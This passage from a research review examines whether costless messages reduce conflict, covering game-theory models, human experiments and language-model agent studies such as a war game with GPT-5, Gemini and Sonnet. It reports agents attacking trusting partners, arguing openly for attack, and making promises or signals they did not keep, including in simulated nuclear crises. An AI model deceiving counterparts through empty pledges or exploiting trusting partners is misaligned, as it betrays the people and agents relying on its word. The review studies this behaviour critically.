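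Baliga and Sjöström explain who sends which message with three types of player. A "very tough" player always arms, so it has no use for knowing what the other will do, and it sends the dovish message. A "normal" player arms only if it is almost sure that the other will, and it sends the dovish message too. A "fairly tough" player wants to do whatever the other does, so it values certainty about the other's choice most and sends the hawkish message. Aumann's worry is therefore partly correct even here, because the most dangerous players and the most peaceful ones send the same message. A dovish message shows that the sender is not a fairly tough player, whose nervousness would otherwise make others nervous too.

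This result shows that talk can prevent an arms race, but is not guaranteed to, because a babbling equilibrium also exists. The result also depends on the game being a Stag Hunt with high probability. Baliga and Sjöström say that it does not apply to decisions to start a war if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then more like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Talk also cannot solve a problem caused by false alarms in a warning system.

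Gyarmathy and Lukyanov reach the opposite conclusion, that free messages carry no information, in a model with different assumptions. Two groups are each permanently "normal" or "bad", and bad groups always fight. In every period an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other, and only the older one can speak. Every sender, normal or bad, gains when the receiver is more likely to hold back. If one message made restraint more likely than another, all senders would choose it, so the receiver would learn nothing from it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, both sides talk, and some players will accept a greater risk of facing an armed opponent in return for certainty. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov acknowledge that letting the receiver reply could make free messages informative in their model too.

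Most of their paper is about messages that cost something to send. They claim that there is an equilibrium in which normal players pay for a reassuring message only if their previous opponent seemed hostile, and that conflicts then start less often but last just as long. Their proof wrongly relies on the claim that a sender with a good past experience gains less from persuading the receiver than a sender with a bad one. Persuasion works only on a normal receiver, and a good experience makes it more likely that the receiver is normal. If the chance that the receiver is bad is 20 per cent after a good experience and 50 per cent after a bad one, the message is worth 0.8 of the full value of persuading a normal receiver to the sender with the good experience, and 0.5 to the other. So whenever the sender with the bad experience is just willing to pay, the sender with the good experience strictly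 prefers to pay, which contradicts the claimed equilibrium.

The model also allows costly messages to leak. If the public learns that a reassurance led to peace, all later players may expect peace and keep it, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a peace trap. If the public learns that a reassurance failed, later players may permanently expect conflict, which they call a conflict trap. Both traps are plausible whether or not the proof holds, because in a Stag Hunt mutual restraint and mutual attack each sustain themselves once everyone expects them.

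### How people respond to free messages

Charness tested Aumann's objection on 252 people in Barcelona. In the games with messages, one player in each pair marked their intended move on a slip of paper, and the other player read it before choosing. Partners changed every round. The experiment used three Stag Hunts, all with a strict incentive to be believed, and a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Game | Senders who announced cooperation | Of these, senders who then cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
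|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

People kept their self-committing promises in the Stag Hunt but broke their promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which were not self-committing. A general reluctance to break one's word therefore can't easily explain the Stag Hunt results. Farrell also seems to have been right that the order of decisions matters. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, cooperation was much lower, although it varied widely between groups. In pairs where the sender had announced cooperation, senders and receivers in one group of six cooperated in all 60 of their choices, while those in another group cooperated in only 3 of 46.

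The data also partly support Aumann. In the three Stag Hunts where the message came first, 30 senders made the safe, uncooperative choice, and only 11 of them had announced it. Charness ran another Stag Hunt in which a player who made the safe choice earned the same amount whatever the other did, and so gained nothing by misleading the other. In that game, 20 of the 23 senders who played safe had announced it. Senders therefore lied more often when they could earn more by lying. Listeners could still trust promises in the three original games because so few senders wanted to play safe after promising to cooperate.

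Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found a larger effect of the incentive to lie. In their experiment both players sent messages. Charness cites figures showing that when both had announced cooperation, players cooperated 50 per cent of the time in a game of Aumann's kind and 96 per cent of the time in one where playing safe paid a fixed amount. The trust thresholds of the two games are similar (0.875 and 0.8), so they probably do not explain most of the gap. When Charness repeated the Aumann-type game with only one player sending messages, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. The results may differ because of the number of players sending messages or because of differences between the participants.

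Threats raise the same problem of belief. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had participants play a game in which a defender faces a series of challengers. Some defenders prefer to fight any challenger and others prefer to give way, and the challengers do not know which kind they face. In one version, the defender could send each challenger a private message saying whether it would fight. Because the messages were private, carrying out a threat could not earn the defender a reputation for keeping its word. Since every defender wants to frighten challengers off, theory predicts that all of them will threaten and that the threats will change nothing.

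Defenders did almost always threaten. Contrary to the prediction, the threats deterred challengers in the early rounds, and defenders who had made a threat became more willing to fight. This change in the defenders suggests that communication does not always reduce conflict. If speaking commits the speaker psychologically, a threat will make fighting more likely, even though a promise would encourage restraint.

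### One-word messages between language models

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) points out that neither cheap talk theory nor experiments on people settle how language model agents will respond to messages. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests this directly by having four agents play a three-round Stag Hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get 0 and each hare hunter gets 3. In the version with communication, every agent broadcasts a single word before choosing.

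In groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), messages raised the cooperation rate from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, messages raised it from 52.2 to 100 per cent. The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they did not name a move.

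The payoffs explain why silence was so damaging. An agent does better by hunting the stag only if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others will hunt it too. If the others choose independently, each must be more than 67 per cent likely to hunt the stag. Four agents that each say "stag" could plausibly raise one another's estimates above that level.

But this game is an easy test of cheap talk. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by tricking them into hunting the stag, and Aumann's objection does not apply. The result shows that these models can use words to coordinate when nobody has a reason to lie, but two agents that could profit from attacking a trusting partner do have a reason. An experimenter could test that case by giving hare hunters more points when the others hunt the stag.

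The improvement may also have come from the prompts. Only agents with a message channel were told that their message should help them "coordinate with others". That instruction might have encouraged cooperation even if no messages had been delivered.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a harder game, a public goods game with punishment. Each of four agents receives 20 tokens a round, and the multiplier for the common pot is either 1.6 or 4.0. After contributing, the agents see what everyone gave and can spend tokens to punish one another. Each token spent takes 3 from the target.

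| Multiplier | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

Messages increased contributions at both multipliers, but the average payoff rose only at the higher one. The incentive to keep a promise also differs between the two. Suppose the other three agents give all their tokens. At a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gets 32 tokens by giving everything and 44 by giving nothing, so a promise to contribute is not self-committing, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At 4.0, the agent gets 80 either way, because every token it gives comes back in full, so it loses nothing by keeping its promise. If all four agents give everything, each ends up with 80 tokens instead of the 20 it would have if nobody gave.

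Punishment can make up for the weak incentive at 1.6. An agent gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, and the others can cancel that gain by spending 4 tokens between them. But each token spent on punishment reduces the group's wealth by 4 tokens, including the one the punisher pays. Raising contributions from 48 to 71 per cent adds about 11 tokens a round to the group's total, so spending 3 tokens a round on punishment would wipe out that gain. Madmoun and Lahlou explain the fall in payoffs this way, writing that agents who signalled cooperation became targets of exploitation and punishment.

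But the payoff figures may not support that explanation. Under the rules, agents that contribute everything at a multiplier of 4.0 earn 80 tokens a round, or 800 over the stated ten rounds. The reported 480 is exactly what they would earn in six rounds. The silent groups must have played more than six rounds, because they averaged 457.9 tokens, and contributing 55 per cent earns only 53 tokens a round before punishment, or 318 in six rounds. If, at both multipliers, the groups with messages played six rounds and the silent groups played ten, then messages actually raised payoffs at 1.6, from about 18 to 21 tokens a round.

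The increase in contributions does not depend on the number of rounds in the same way. At the low multiplier it is hard for the theory to explain, because selfish agents should ignore promises that nobody has an incentive to keep, unless they expect punishment to enforce them. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the experiment with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, but only at the multiplier of 4.0, where an agent loses nothing by keeping a promise. They report that cooperation rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

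## An experiment in which a message channel lowered the rate of war

In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, no agent could gain by misleading the others. Chupilkin tested messages in a harder setting, a game in which an agent does best when it attacks a peaceful partner.

The experiment compares four versions of this game. In the baseline, two agents play without a message channel and don't know how many periods there will be. One variant adds a third agent. In another, the two agents are told that there will be exactly ten periods. The last variant adds a public message channel to the baseline. The program stops every game after ten periods if nobody has attacked, so announcing the length changes only what the agents know.

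The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers, because Chupilkin wanted to avoid setting an arbitrary scale and encouraging the models to do arithmetic. The four models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each played 20 games against copies of itself in each version, for a total of 320. The table shows how many games ended in war, calculated from the percentages Chupilkin reports.

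| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known length | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Gemini | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

When the agents knew the length of the game, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, went to war every time.

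Adding a third agent would increase the number of wars even if each agent were no more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. If each agent had attacked as often as in the baseline, about 71 per cent of the three-agent games would have ended in war. In fact 81.3 per cent did, so individual agents were also more likely to attack. This fits the earlier calculation that an agent needs more trust to hold back when two others must also do so.

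### How much the channel changed

The war rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with messages than in the baseline, but the drop varied greatly between models. The rate fell by 45 points for GPT-5 Mini and by 40 for Gemini. If messages had no effect on a model, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a hundred experiments of this size. The rate fell by 5 points for GPT-5, a difference of one game. Sonnet had no wars in the baseline, so its rate could not fall.

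Chupilkin also estimates the effect with a regression that gives each model its own baseline rate of war. The estimate is again 22.5 points, with a standard error of 5.8, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 34 points. Every model played the same number of games in each version, so the regression had to give the same figure as the simple comparison, and it shows the estimate's precision without adding independent evidence.

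The reduction also remains if any one model is left out. Without both Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, it almost disappears, with wars falling only from 19 in 40 games to 18. The experiment therefore found a large effect in two models and almost none in a third, and it could not have found one in the fourth.

### What the agents wrote

Each model used the channel differently. GPT-5 Mini repeated a simple pledge: "I will do DO_NOTHING this period. Will you do the same?" Sonnet wrote about partnership and mutual trust, and celebrated "ten periods of perfect cooperation". Gemini argued that both sides would gain from letting the game continue. GPT-5 proposed rules for keeping the peace in some games and argued openly for attack in others.

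Chupilkin sorted the messages by content. Arguments for attack made up 48.6 per cent of GPT-5's messages, and proposals for rules made up 29.2 per cent. Sonnet used the language of trust in 37.0 per cent of its messages, appealed to shared gains in 16.5 per cent and argued for attack in only 0.2 per cent. Gemini appealed to shared gains in 35.9 per cent, used the language of trust in 25.5 per cent and argued for attack in 9.1 per cent. Only 10.8 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's messages counted as reciprocal pledges, and a large share were classed as "other/unclear", even though the model kept repeating the same pledge. The categories may therefore miss some of what they are meant to capture.

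These percentages mostly describe peaceful games, because a game that ends in the first period contains two messages and one that lasts all ten periods contains 20. Gemini's ten wars can have produced only about 20 messages, compared with about 200 from its ten peaceful games. Talk of trust and shared gains may therefore be common because peace gave the agents more periods to write it in. In Sonnet's case, such talk cannot have prevented any wars, because Sonnet was just as peaceful without the channel.

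The arguments for attack had even less chance to influence anyone. In one game, a GPT-5 agent wrote, "Given these payoffs, ATTACK strictly dominates DO_NOTHING. I'm attacking now." Chupilkin presents this as a reply to the other agent's cooperative proposal, but the two messages were probably written at the same time. All but one of the wars with messages began in the first period, when neither agent had seen any message from the other. Either way, a message sent with an attack can't affect the other agent's choice, because the attack ends the game.

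### The promise to announce an attack

Some GPT-5 agents tried to prevent surprise attacks. One publicly promised never to attack without first declaring "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Another suggested that a side that wanted to end the peace should say so one turn ahead "so we both attack together".

The rule is workable because a warning written in one period becomes readable in the next, just before the attack it announces. But an agent that wants to attack has no reason to follow the rule. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that attacks a trusting partner without warning gets 5. If it gives a warning, it gets 3 in that period, because both sides are still holding back. The partner then reads the warning and attacks too, since holding back while the other attacks is its worst outcome. Both get 1 in that period, so the agent that gave the warning gets at most 4 in total.

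The ranking in Chupilkin's prompt also allows payoffs that make an announced attack better than a surprise attack. If mutual restraint had a payoff of 4.5, for example, the announced attack could be worth 5.5. But the agent would then do even better by not attacking, because another period of peace has a higher payoff than a period of mutual attack. An announced attack is therefore never the best plan for an agent that expects its partner to keep the peace.

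Only agents that intend to stay peaceful have a reason to accept the warning rule and keep to it, and an ordinary promise of peace would serve them just as well. A promise to give a warning, like a promise of peace, is self-committing for an agent that prefers lasting peace to a surprise attack, but it is not self-signalling. The rule could even make a surprise attack easier if the partner took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. The partner also cannot punish a broken promise, because the game is already over.

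Language models do not always follow through on announcements like these. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that agents in one-shot games did not take the action they had announced in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Payne reports that models in nuclear crises signalled intentions they did not mean to follow.

Chupilkin gives no example of an agent issuing the warning. Only GPT-5 regularly proposed such rules, and it went to war in 18 of its 20 games with messages. A sincere proposal might still reassure a partner that feared a surprise attack, but the partner could not read it until the second period, when the danger had mostly passed.

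### Nearly every war began before anyone could read a message

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict "by enabling signaling and reciprocity". This is hard to reconcile with when the wars began.

| | Baseline | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 80 | 80 |
| Wars that began in period 1 | 51 | 33 |
| Games that reached period 2 | 29 | 47 |
| Wars that began later | 1 | 1 |

Agents fought 18 fewer wars when they could send messages, and the whole difference arose in the first period. The public log was still empty then, and neither agent had received a signal or done anything the other could reciprocate.

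Agents in the baseline games had no message channel. Of the 29 baseline games that reached the second period, 28 also stayed peaceful until the program stopped them, so messages are not necessary for lasting peace in this game.

Messages might still help keep the peace among models more inclined to attack, but the numbers are too small to show whether they did. Of the 29 baseline games that reached the second period, 20 were Sonnet's and only nine came from the other three models. One of those nine later ended in war, compared with one of the 27 games in which those three models reached the second period with messages.

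The argument depends on agents seeing each message only after the period in which it was sent. Chupilkin writes that the log is "visible to both agents in subsequent periods" and that the agents choose independently within each period. If the program had prompted Agent A first and immediately logged its message, Agent B could have read it before making its first choice. The description rules this out, and the code, which Chupilkin plans to publish, could confirm it. Lorè and colleagues, by contrast, show agents both messages before either acts, so a message can influence even the first move.

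### What could have changed the first move

The agents with a channel must have received different instructions from the start, because their prompt had to include the option to send public messages. Chupilkin prints only the baseline prompt, so the exact difference in wording is unknown.

The baseline prompt is ambiguous. It tells agents to include a message in every reply but does not explain what the message is for or who will read it. Some baseline agents may therefore have thought they were writing to their partner, although the program never delivers the messages. If so, both groups believed they could talk, and the difference between them came from how explicitly the prompt described the channel.

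One possible explanation is that the agents expected to talk later. An agent that knows about the channel might expect messages to protect the peace in later rounds, and it needs much less trust to hold back if it thinks early peace will last. It could then hold back in the first period even if it trusted its partner no more than before. It might also expect more restraint from a partner that knows about the channel. In either case, Chupilkin's explanation would be partly right, because the agents would be acting on the prospect of reciprocity.

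Writing its own pledge might also make an agent less willing to attack. The reply format makes this less likely, because the agent gives its action before its message. A pledge could influence the action only if the model had planned both before answering, as models that reason before they reply can do. Agents in the baseline also had a message to write, so writing alone cannot explain the difference, although a pledge might affect an agent more if it knows someone will read it.

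There is some evidence that language models often fail to keep written promises. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated market made only 31.5 per cent of the transfers of money or products they had promised in emails classed as neutral. But those agents had to remember a promise and act on it later, so some of the failures may have been lapses rather than changes of mind. Chupilkin's agents, by contrast, state their action and their pledge in the same reply.

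The extra wording may also have encouraged cooperation directly. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and varied how the prompt presented it. Changing the framing of the game, for example by using moral language, moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 19.3 points. Describing the same persona differently lowered the rate from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the persona's description moved the rate by up to 77.7 points, but the game's framing moved it by only 3.3. Wording can therefore have effects as large as the one Chupilkin found, and these effects can differ just as much between models.

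Mentioning a source of information can change a model's choice even when the information is missing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B almost always defected in a standard one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but all three cooperated at least some of the time when told that a score for their similarity to the other player existed but was currently unavailable. A prompt that mentions a message channel might have a similar effect before the channel contains any messages.

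In response to concerns about wording, Chupilkin argues that no experiment can test every prompt, and that the results should instead be stable within a clearly specified design. That is a reasonable reply to a demand for the same result from every prompt, but it does not settle this question, because in the first period the two versions of the game differ only in their prompts. Researchers could test the explanations with a small experiment that reruns only the first period with slight changes to the description of the channel.

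### Why the remaining wars were more one-sided

With messages, only one agent attacked in 27 of the 34 wars (79 per cent), compared with 25 of 52 (48 per cent) in the baseline. Chupilkin infers that communication is especially effective at preventing both sides from striking first. But the number of these one-sided wars hardly changed, and their share would have grown even if messages had simply made each agent less likely to attack.

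In the baseline, 79 of the 160 agents attacked, or about half. With messages, 41 attacked, or about a quarter. If agents decide independently and each attacks with a probability of one half, both attack in a quarter of games and exactly one attacks in half of them, so two thirds of wars are one-sided. If the probability is one quarter, both attack in 1 of 16 games and exactly one attacks in 6 of 16, so 86 per cent of wars are one-sided.

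This calculation treats all the agents as equally aggressive, although GPT-5 attacked far more often than Sonnet. A better estimate infers each model's attack rate from its own war rate. On this estimate, the one-sided share would rise from 49 to 66 per cent, so fewer attacks explain about 17 points of the 31-point increase.

The rest of the increase amounts to about five wars, which may be chance. It might also have arisen because one of the ag	labels, A or B, made a model more likely to attack. The agents could not have used messages to coordinate their first moves, because neither had read any by then.

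### Similar experiments on other models

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Chupilkin's game on newer models. The closest experiment is a public goods game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), though most of the models it tests are older than GPT-5. Five copies of the same model each receive 20 tokens a round, and contributions to the common pot are multiplied by 1.6. When there is a message channel, agents read the messages before they contribute.

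Public messages raised the average cooperation rate across six models from 59 to 92 per cent. An agent counted as cooperating if it contributed anything. The effect again depended on the model. Grok 3's cooperation rose from 4.5 to 95 per cent, while Qwen Plus reached only 62 per cent even when it could send both public and private messages. When agents could send only private messages, the average was 70 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less than it did without messages (31.5 against 55.5 per cent). Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages allow side deals, while public ones create norms that the whole group follows.

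The figures for single models are less reliable than the average. In another experiment in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time under apparently the same silent conditions. If that were the right baseline, public messages could have raised its cooperation only slightly. Each condition had only five trials, so large swings between experiments are not surprising.

Newer models do not always make peace when they can talk. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game whose players included Gemini Flash 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models exchanged 1,804 free messages but accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. Refusing peace could be sensible, because a win was worth three points and an agreed peace only one. These counts do not show whether the models would have fought more without messages.

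Models' behaviour without a message channel may also have changed since Chupilkin's experiment. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all six of the recent models they tested consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas. Repeating the game enabled cooperation, but much less of it when agents kept changing partners. Each of Chupilkin's agents always faced a copy of itself, so the experiment does not show whether a channel would lower the rate of war between different models, such as GPT-5 and Sonnet.

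Peaceful self-play can also come from a fixed habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six agents contribute to a shared fund that protected their savings from a possible disaster. Four of the five models kept contributing even when the risk of disaster was zero and contributing could only reduce their savings. Sonnet's peacefulness in Chupilkin's baseline was not a fixed habit, since Sonnet went to war in 6 of 20 games when a third agent was added and in all 20 when it knew the length of the game.

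## Whether the words or the channel do the work

In Chupilkin's game, agents with a message channel attacked less often in the first period, before they had read any message, so the content of the messages cannot explain the difference. In other experiments, agents read each other's messages before every choice, so the content could affect what they choose.

A message channel can change four things. It can give an agent information about what the other plans to do. It can make the sender more likely to follow a plan it has stated. It puts more text in front of the agent, and any extra text can change a language model's answer. The prompt also has to mention the channel, which may change what an agent expects even if no messages are sent. All four differ between games with and without a channel, so separating their effects takes further experiments.

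| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the other's plan | Replace a peaceful message with a hostile one of the same length | The reader holds back less often |
| Attachment to one's own stated plan | Let agents write messages, but deliver none | Writers hold back more often than agents that wrote nothing |
| More text | Show irrelevant text that is not labelled as a message | It works as well as a real message |
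| Knowledge of the channel | Describe the channel, but open it only after the first choice | First choices are more peaceful than in games with no channel |

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports similar tests on people, using a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When partners met only after choosing, 21 per cent cooperated, and meeting in silence for ten seconds beforehand made little difference. Cooperation rose to 43 per cent when partners could talk for two minutes but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, and to 77 per cent when their talk was unrestricted. Using participants' predictions of each other's choices, the paper attributes about 74 per cent of the increase to recognising cooperative partners and 26 per cent to the commitment that a promise creates.

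*How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports that people cooperated more after communicating about the game, but not after communicating about something else. Sending a message about the game and receiving a cooperative one each had an effect. For people, information and attachment both seem to matter, while contact alone has little effect.

### Steadier play and more cooperation

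Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 pairs of language model agents through ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. The agents were small open versions of Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. In Snowdrift, an agent scores highest by defecting against a cooperative partner and lowest when both defect, so it should cooperate if it expects its partner to defect. In Harmony, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does.

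Each game came in six framings, such as business, friendship and international relations. For every combination of model, game and framing, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without. Agents with a channel each wrote one short sentence a round and read the other agent's sentence before choosing. They did not know how many rounds there would be.

The main measure was the switch rate, or how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. Ten rounds give nine chances to switch, so an agent that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five has a rate of 11 per cent, while one that alternates throughout has a rate of 100 per cent. An agent that always defects has a rate of zero, as does one that always cooperates, so a low rate indicates consistent play but not necessarily cooperation.

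Messages lowered the average switch rate from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Play became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and it became less steady in five. All five involved Falcon or Gemma and used a friendship or team framing.

Qwen and Granite together account for almost nine tenths of the average drop. Qwen's average rate fell from 94 to 11 per cent and Granite's from 92 to 18, whereas Falcon's fell from 37 to 29 and Gemma's from 32 to 17.

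Without messages, about 92 per cent of Qwen agents and 83 per cent of Granite agents switched between cooperating and defecting at every opportunity. An agent choosing at random in each round would switch at most half the time on average, so random choice does not explain this pattern. Agents of both models alternated even in Harmony, a game in which an agent never gains by defecting. In that game, both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, and most of these pairs switched together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

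Neither fear nor reciprocity explains this. Two agents that start with the same action and copy each other's last move would repeat that action forever. Lorè and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the models may avoid repeating their own last action. If so, a message might break the habit simply because the agent writes a sentence between one action and the next.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the same models, also suggests that random sampling was not the cause. It used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and measured how far average cooperation strayed from a smooth curve over the rounds. Messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of 24 comparisons. Without messages, Qwen and Granite remained erratic in nearly every framing, even when the program made them give their most likely answer each time. Rewording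 the instructions, also without messages, cut Qwen's erratic movement in the business framing by more than two thirds.

In the later experiment, steadier play did come with more cooperation and higher payoffs.

| Game | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, messages | Payoff per round, no messages | Payoff per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 72% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
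| Snowdrift | 48% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

Qwen and Granite again account for much of these averages, and they gained a great deal just by no longer alternating. Falcon and Gemma are better evidence about conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised their cooperation rates by 9 and 11 points. In the Stag Hunt, where free messages should in theory be more likely to work, neither model's rate clearly changed, but both already cooperated about 90% of the time.

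### Swapping the messages

To find out what agents were responding to, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 choices from the games with messages. They kept the earlier rounds and changed only the text shown just before the choice. The irrelevant text they substituted began "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd."

In the replays, Lorè and colleagues recorded the probability that the model would choose each action, without continuing the games, and used these probabilities to calculate how often it would switch. If an agent would cooperate with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.8 in the next, the chance that its two actions differ is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced this expected switch rate by, compared with showing no message. A negative number means that play became less steady.

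| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

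Some of the steadying effect seems to come from the presence of text, whatever it says. Irrelevant sentences steadied Falcon's play about as much as the partner's message did, and in Qwen they had more than half the message's effect. They mostly made Qwen more certain of its choice in a given round, while the partner's message did this and also kept Qwen's preference from drifting between rounds.

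The label on a message also matters. Qwen responded strongly to a sentence that appeared to come from its partner, and it made no difference that Qwen itself had written the sentence. This suggests that Qwen treats such a sentence as evidence about its partner. It does not show that the messages conveyed the partner's real plan, because both agents were copies of one model and probably wrote similar things. The prompt also told agents not to reveal their actions or strategy, so most messages could express goodwill but not a definite plan.

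There is little sign here that the agents became attached to their own messages. Seeing those messages steadied both Qwen and Falcon less than irrelevant text did. But this is a weak test, because an agent that may not state a plan has little to become attached to.

The choice of control can make messages look more effective than they are. When text was labelled as coming from the partner, the real message did better than irrelevant text in all four models, by 21 points in Qwen and 10 in Granite. In Granite, however, the real message had almost no effect, and the gap arose because irrelevant text made play less steady. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) similarly warns that two systems whose agents exchange internal states instead of words can show the same overall effect even though its components differ.

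The replays also leave much of Granite's behaviour unexplained. Messages lowered its switch rate by 73.5 points in the full games, yet deleting the latest message in the replays changed almost nothing. The drop may have come from something the replays kept the same, such as the earlier messages, the steady play that accompanied them or the instructions describing the channel. No replay removed those instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing about the channel mattered.

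*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models respond to the content of messages or merely to the presence of text. Pairs of agents exchanged either sentences or lists of ten numbers. In some games, a program replaced the agents' lists with random numbers. In one-shot games, agents' choices were related to the numbers the other agent had written in 44 of 117 tests, and to the random numbers in none of 53. The agents therefore responded to something in each other's lists, though people found the lists hard to interpret.

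The mere presence of random numbers could still affect behaviour. They lowered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 95 to 59 per cent between two Mistral Large agents with cooperative personalities. Ordinary language did not always help either. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33 per cent of the time when they could exchange sentences, compared with 74 per cent across the other versions, including silence.

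### Comparing words with conduct

Lorè and colleagues also tested whether agents interpreted a message differently depending on what the partner had just done. They inserted one of two standard messages, a friendly one in which the sender promised to pursue mutual benefit or a selfish one in which the sender said it would pursue its own highest score. They paired each message with a made-up report that the partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round. The table shows how many percentage points the expected switch rate changed when the message was selfish instead of friendly.

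| Partner's last move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | +3.2 | +39.8 | +11.9 | +19.9 |
| Defected | −3.6 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −12.7 |

After a partner cooperated, a selfish message made play less steady than a friendly one did. After a partner defected, a selfish message made play steadier, though hardly at all in Falcon. One interpretation is that agents choose more consistently when the partner's words match its conduct.

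If messages worked only as extra text, two sentences of nearly the same length should have had similar effects whatever the partner had done. They did not, so content matters in all four models, although only slightly in Qwen. But the result concerns how steady an agent's choice is, and an agent that becomes surer of its choice after a defection and a selfish message may be surer that it should defect.

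### Removing an internal direction

In their last experiment, Lorè and colleagues examined the models' internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers separately averaged Qwen's states after the friendly message and after the selfish message, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible states. They repeated this for Falcon.

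Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it. If the state were (3, 4) and the direction pointed along the first number, removing it would leave (0, 4). Lorè and colleagues did this each time the model chose a move in new ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, one layer at a time. They did not alter the state while the model wrote messages, and they compared each game with an unaltered one.

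Both models have 28 layers. Removing the direction at layer 20, 22 or 24 significantly increased switching in both models, but removing it at layer 18 or earlier did not. The effect was largest at layer 22 in Qwen, where the switch rate rose from 6 to 70 per cent, and at layer 20 in Falcon, where it rose by 58 percentage points. Qwen's confidence in each choice remained high, so it had gone back to alternating rather than started choosing at random.

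Steady play therefore depends on something in these late layers, but it may not be the message. Friendly and selfish messages also favour different actions, so the direction might represent a leaning towards cooperation that exists without any message. Lorè and colleagues did not remove a random direction for comparison, so removing other directions at these layers might also disrupt play. Repeating the experiment in games without messages would help, especially with Falcon, which played those games fairly steadily in some framings.

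### When agents know that messages are hidden

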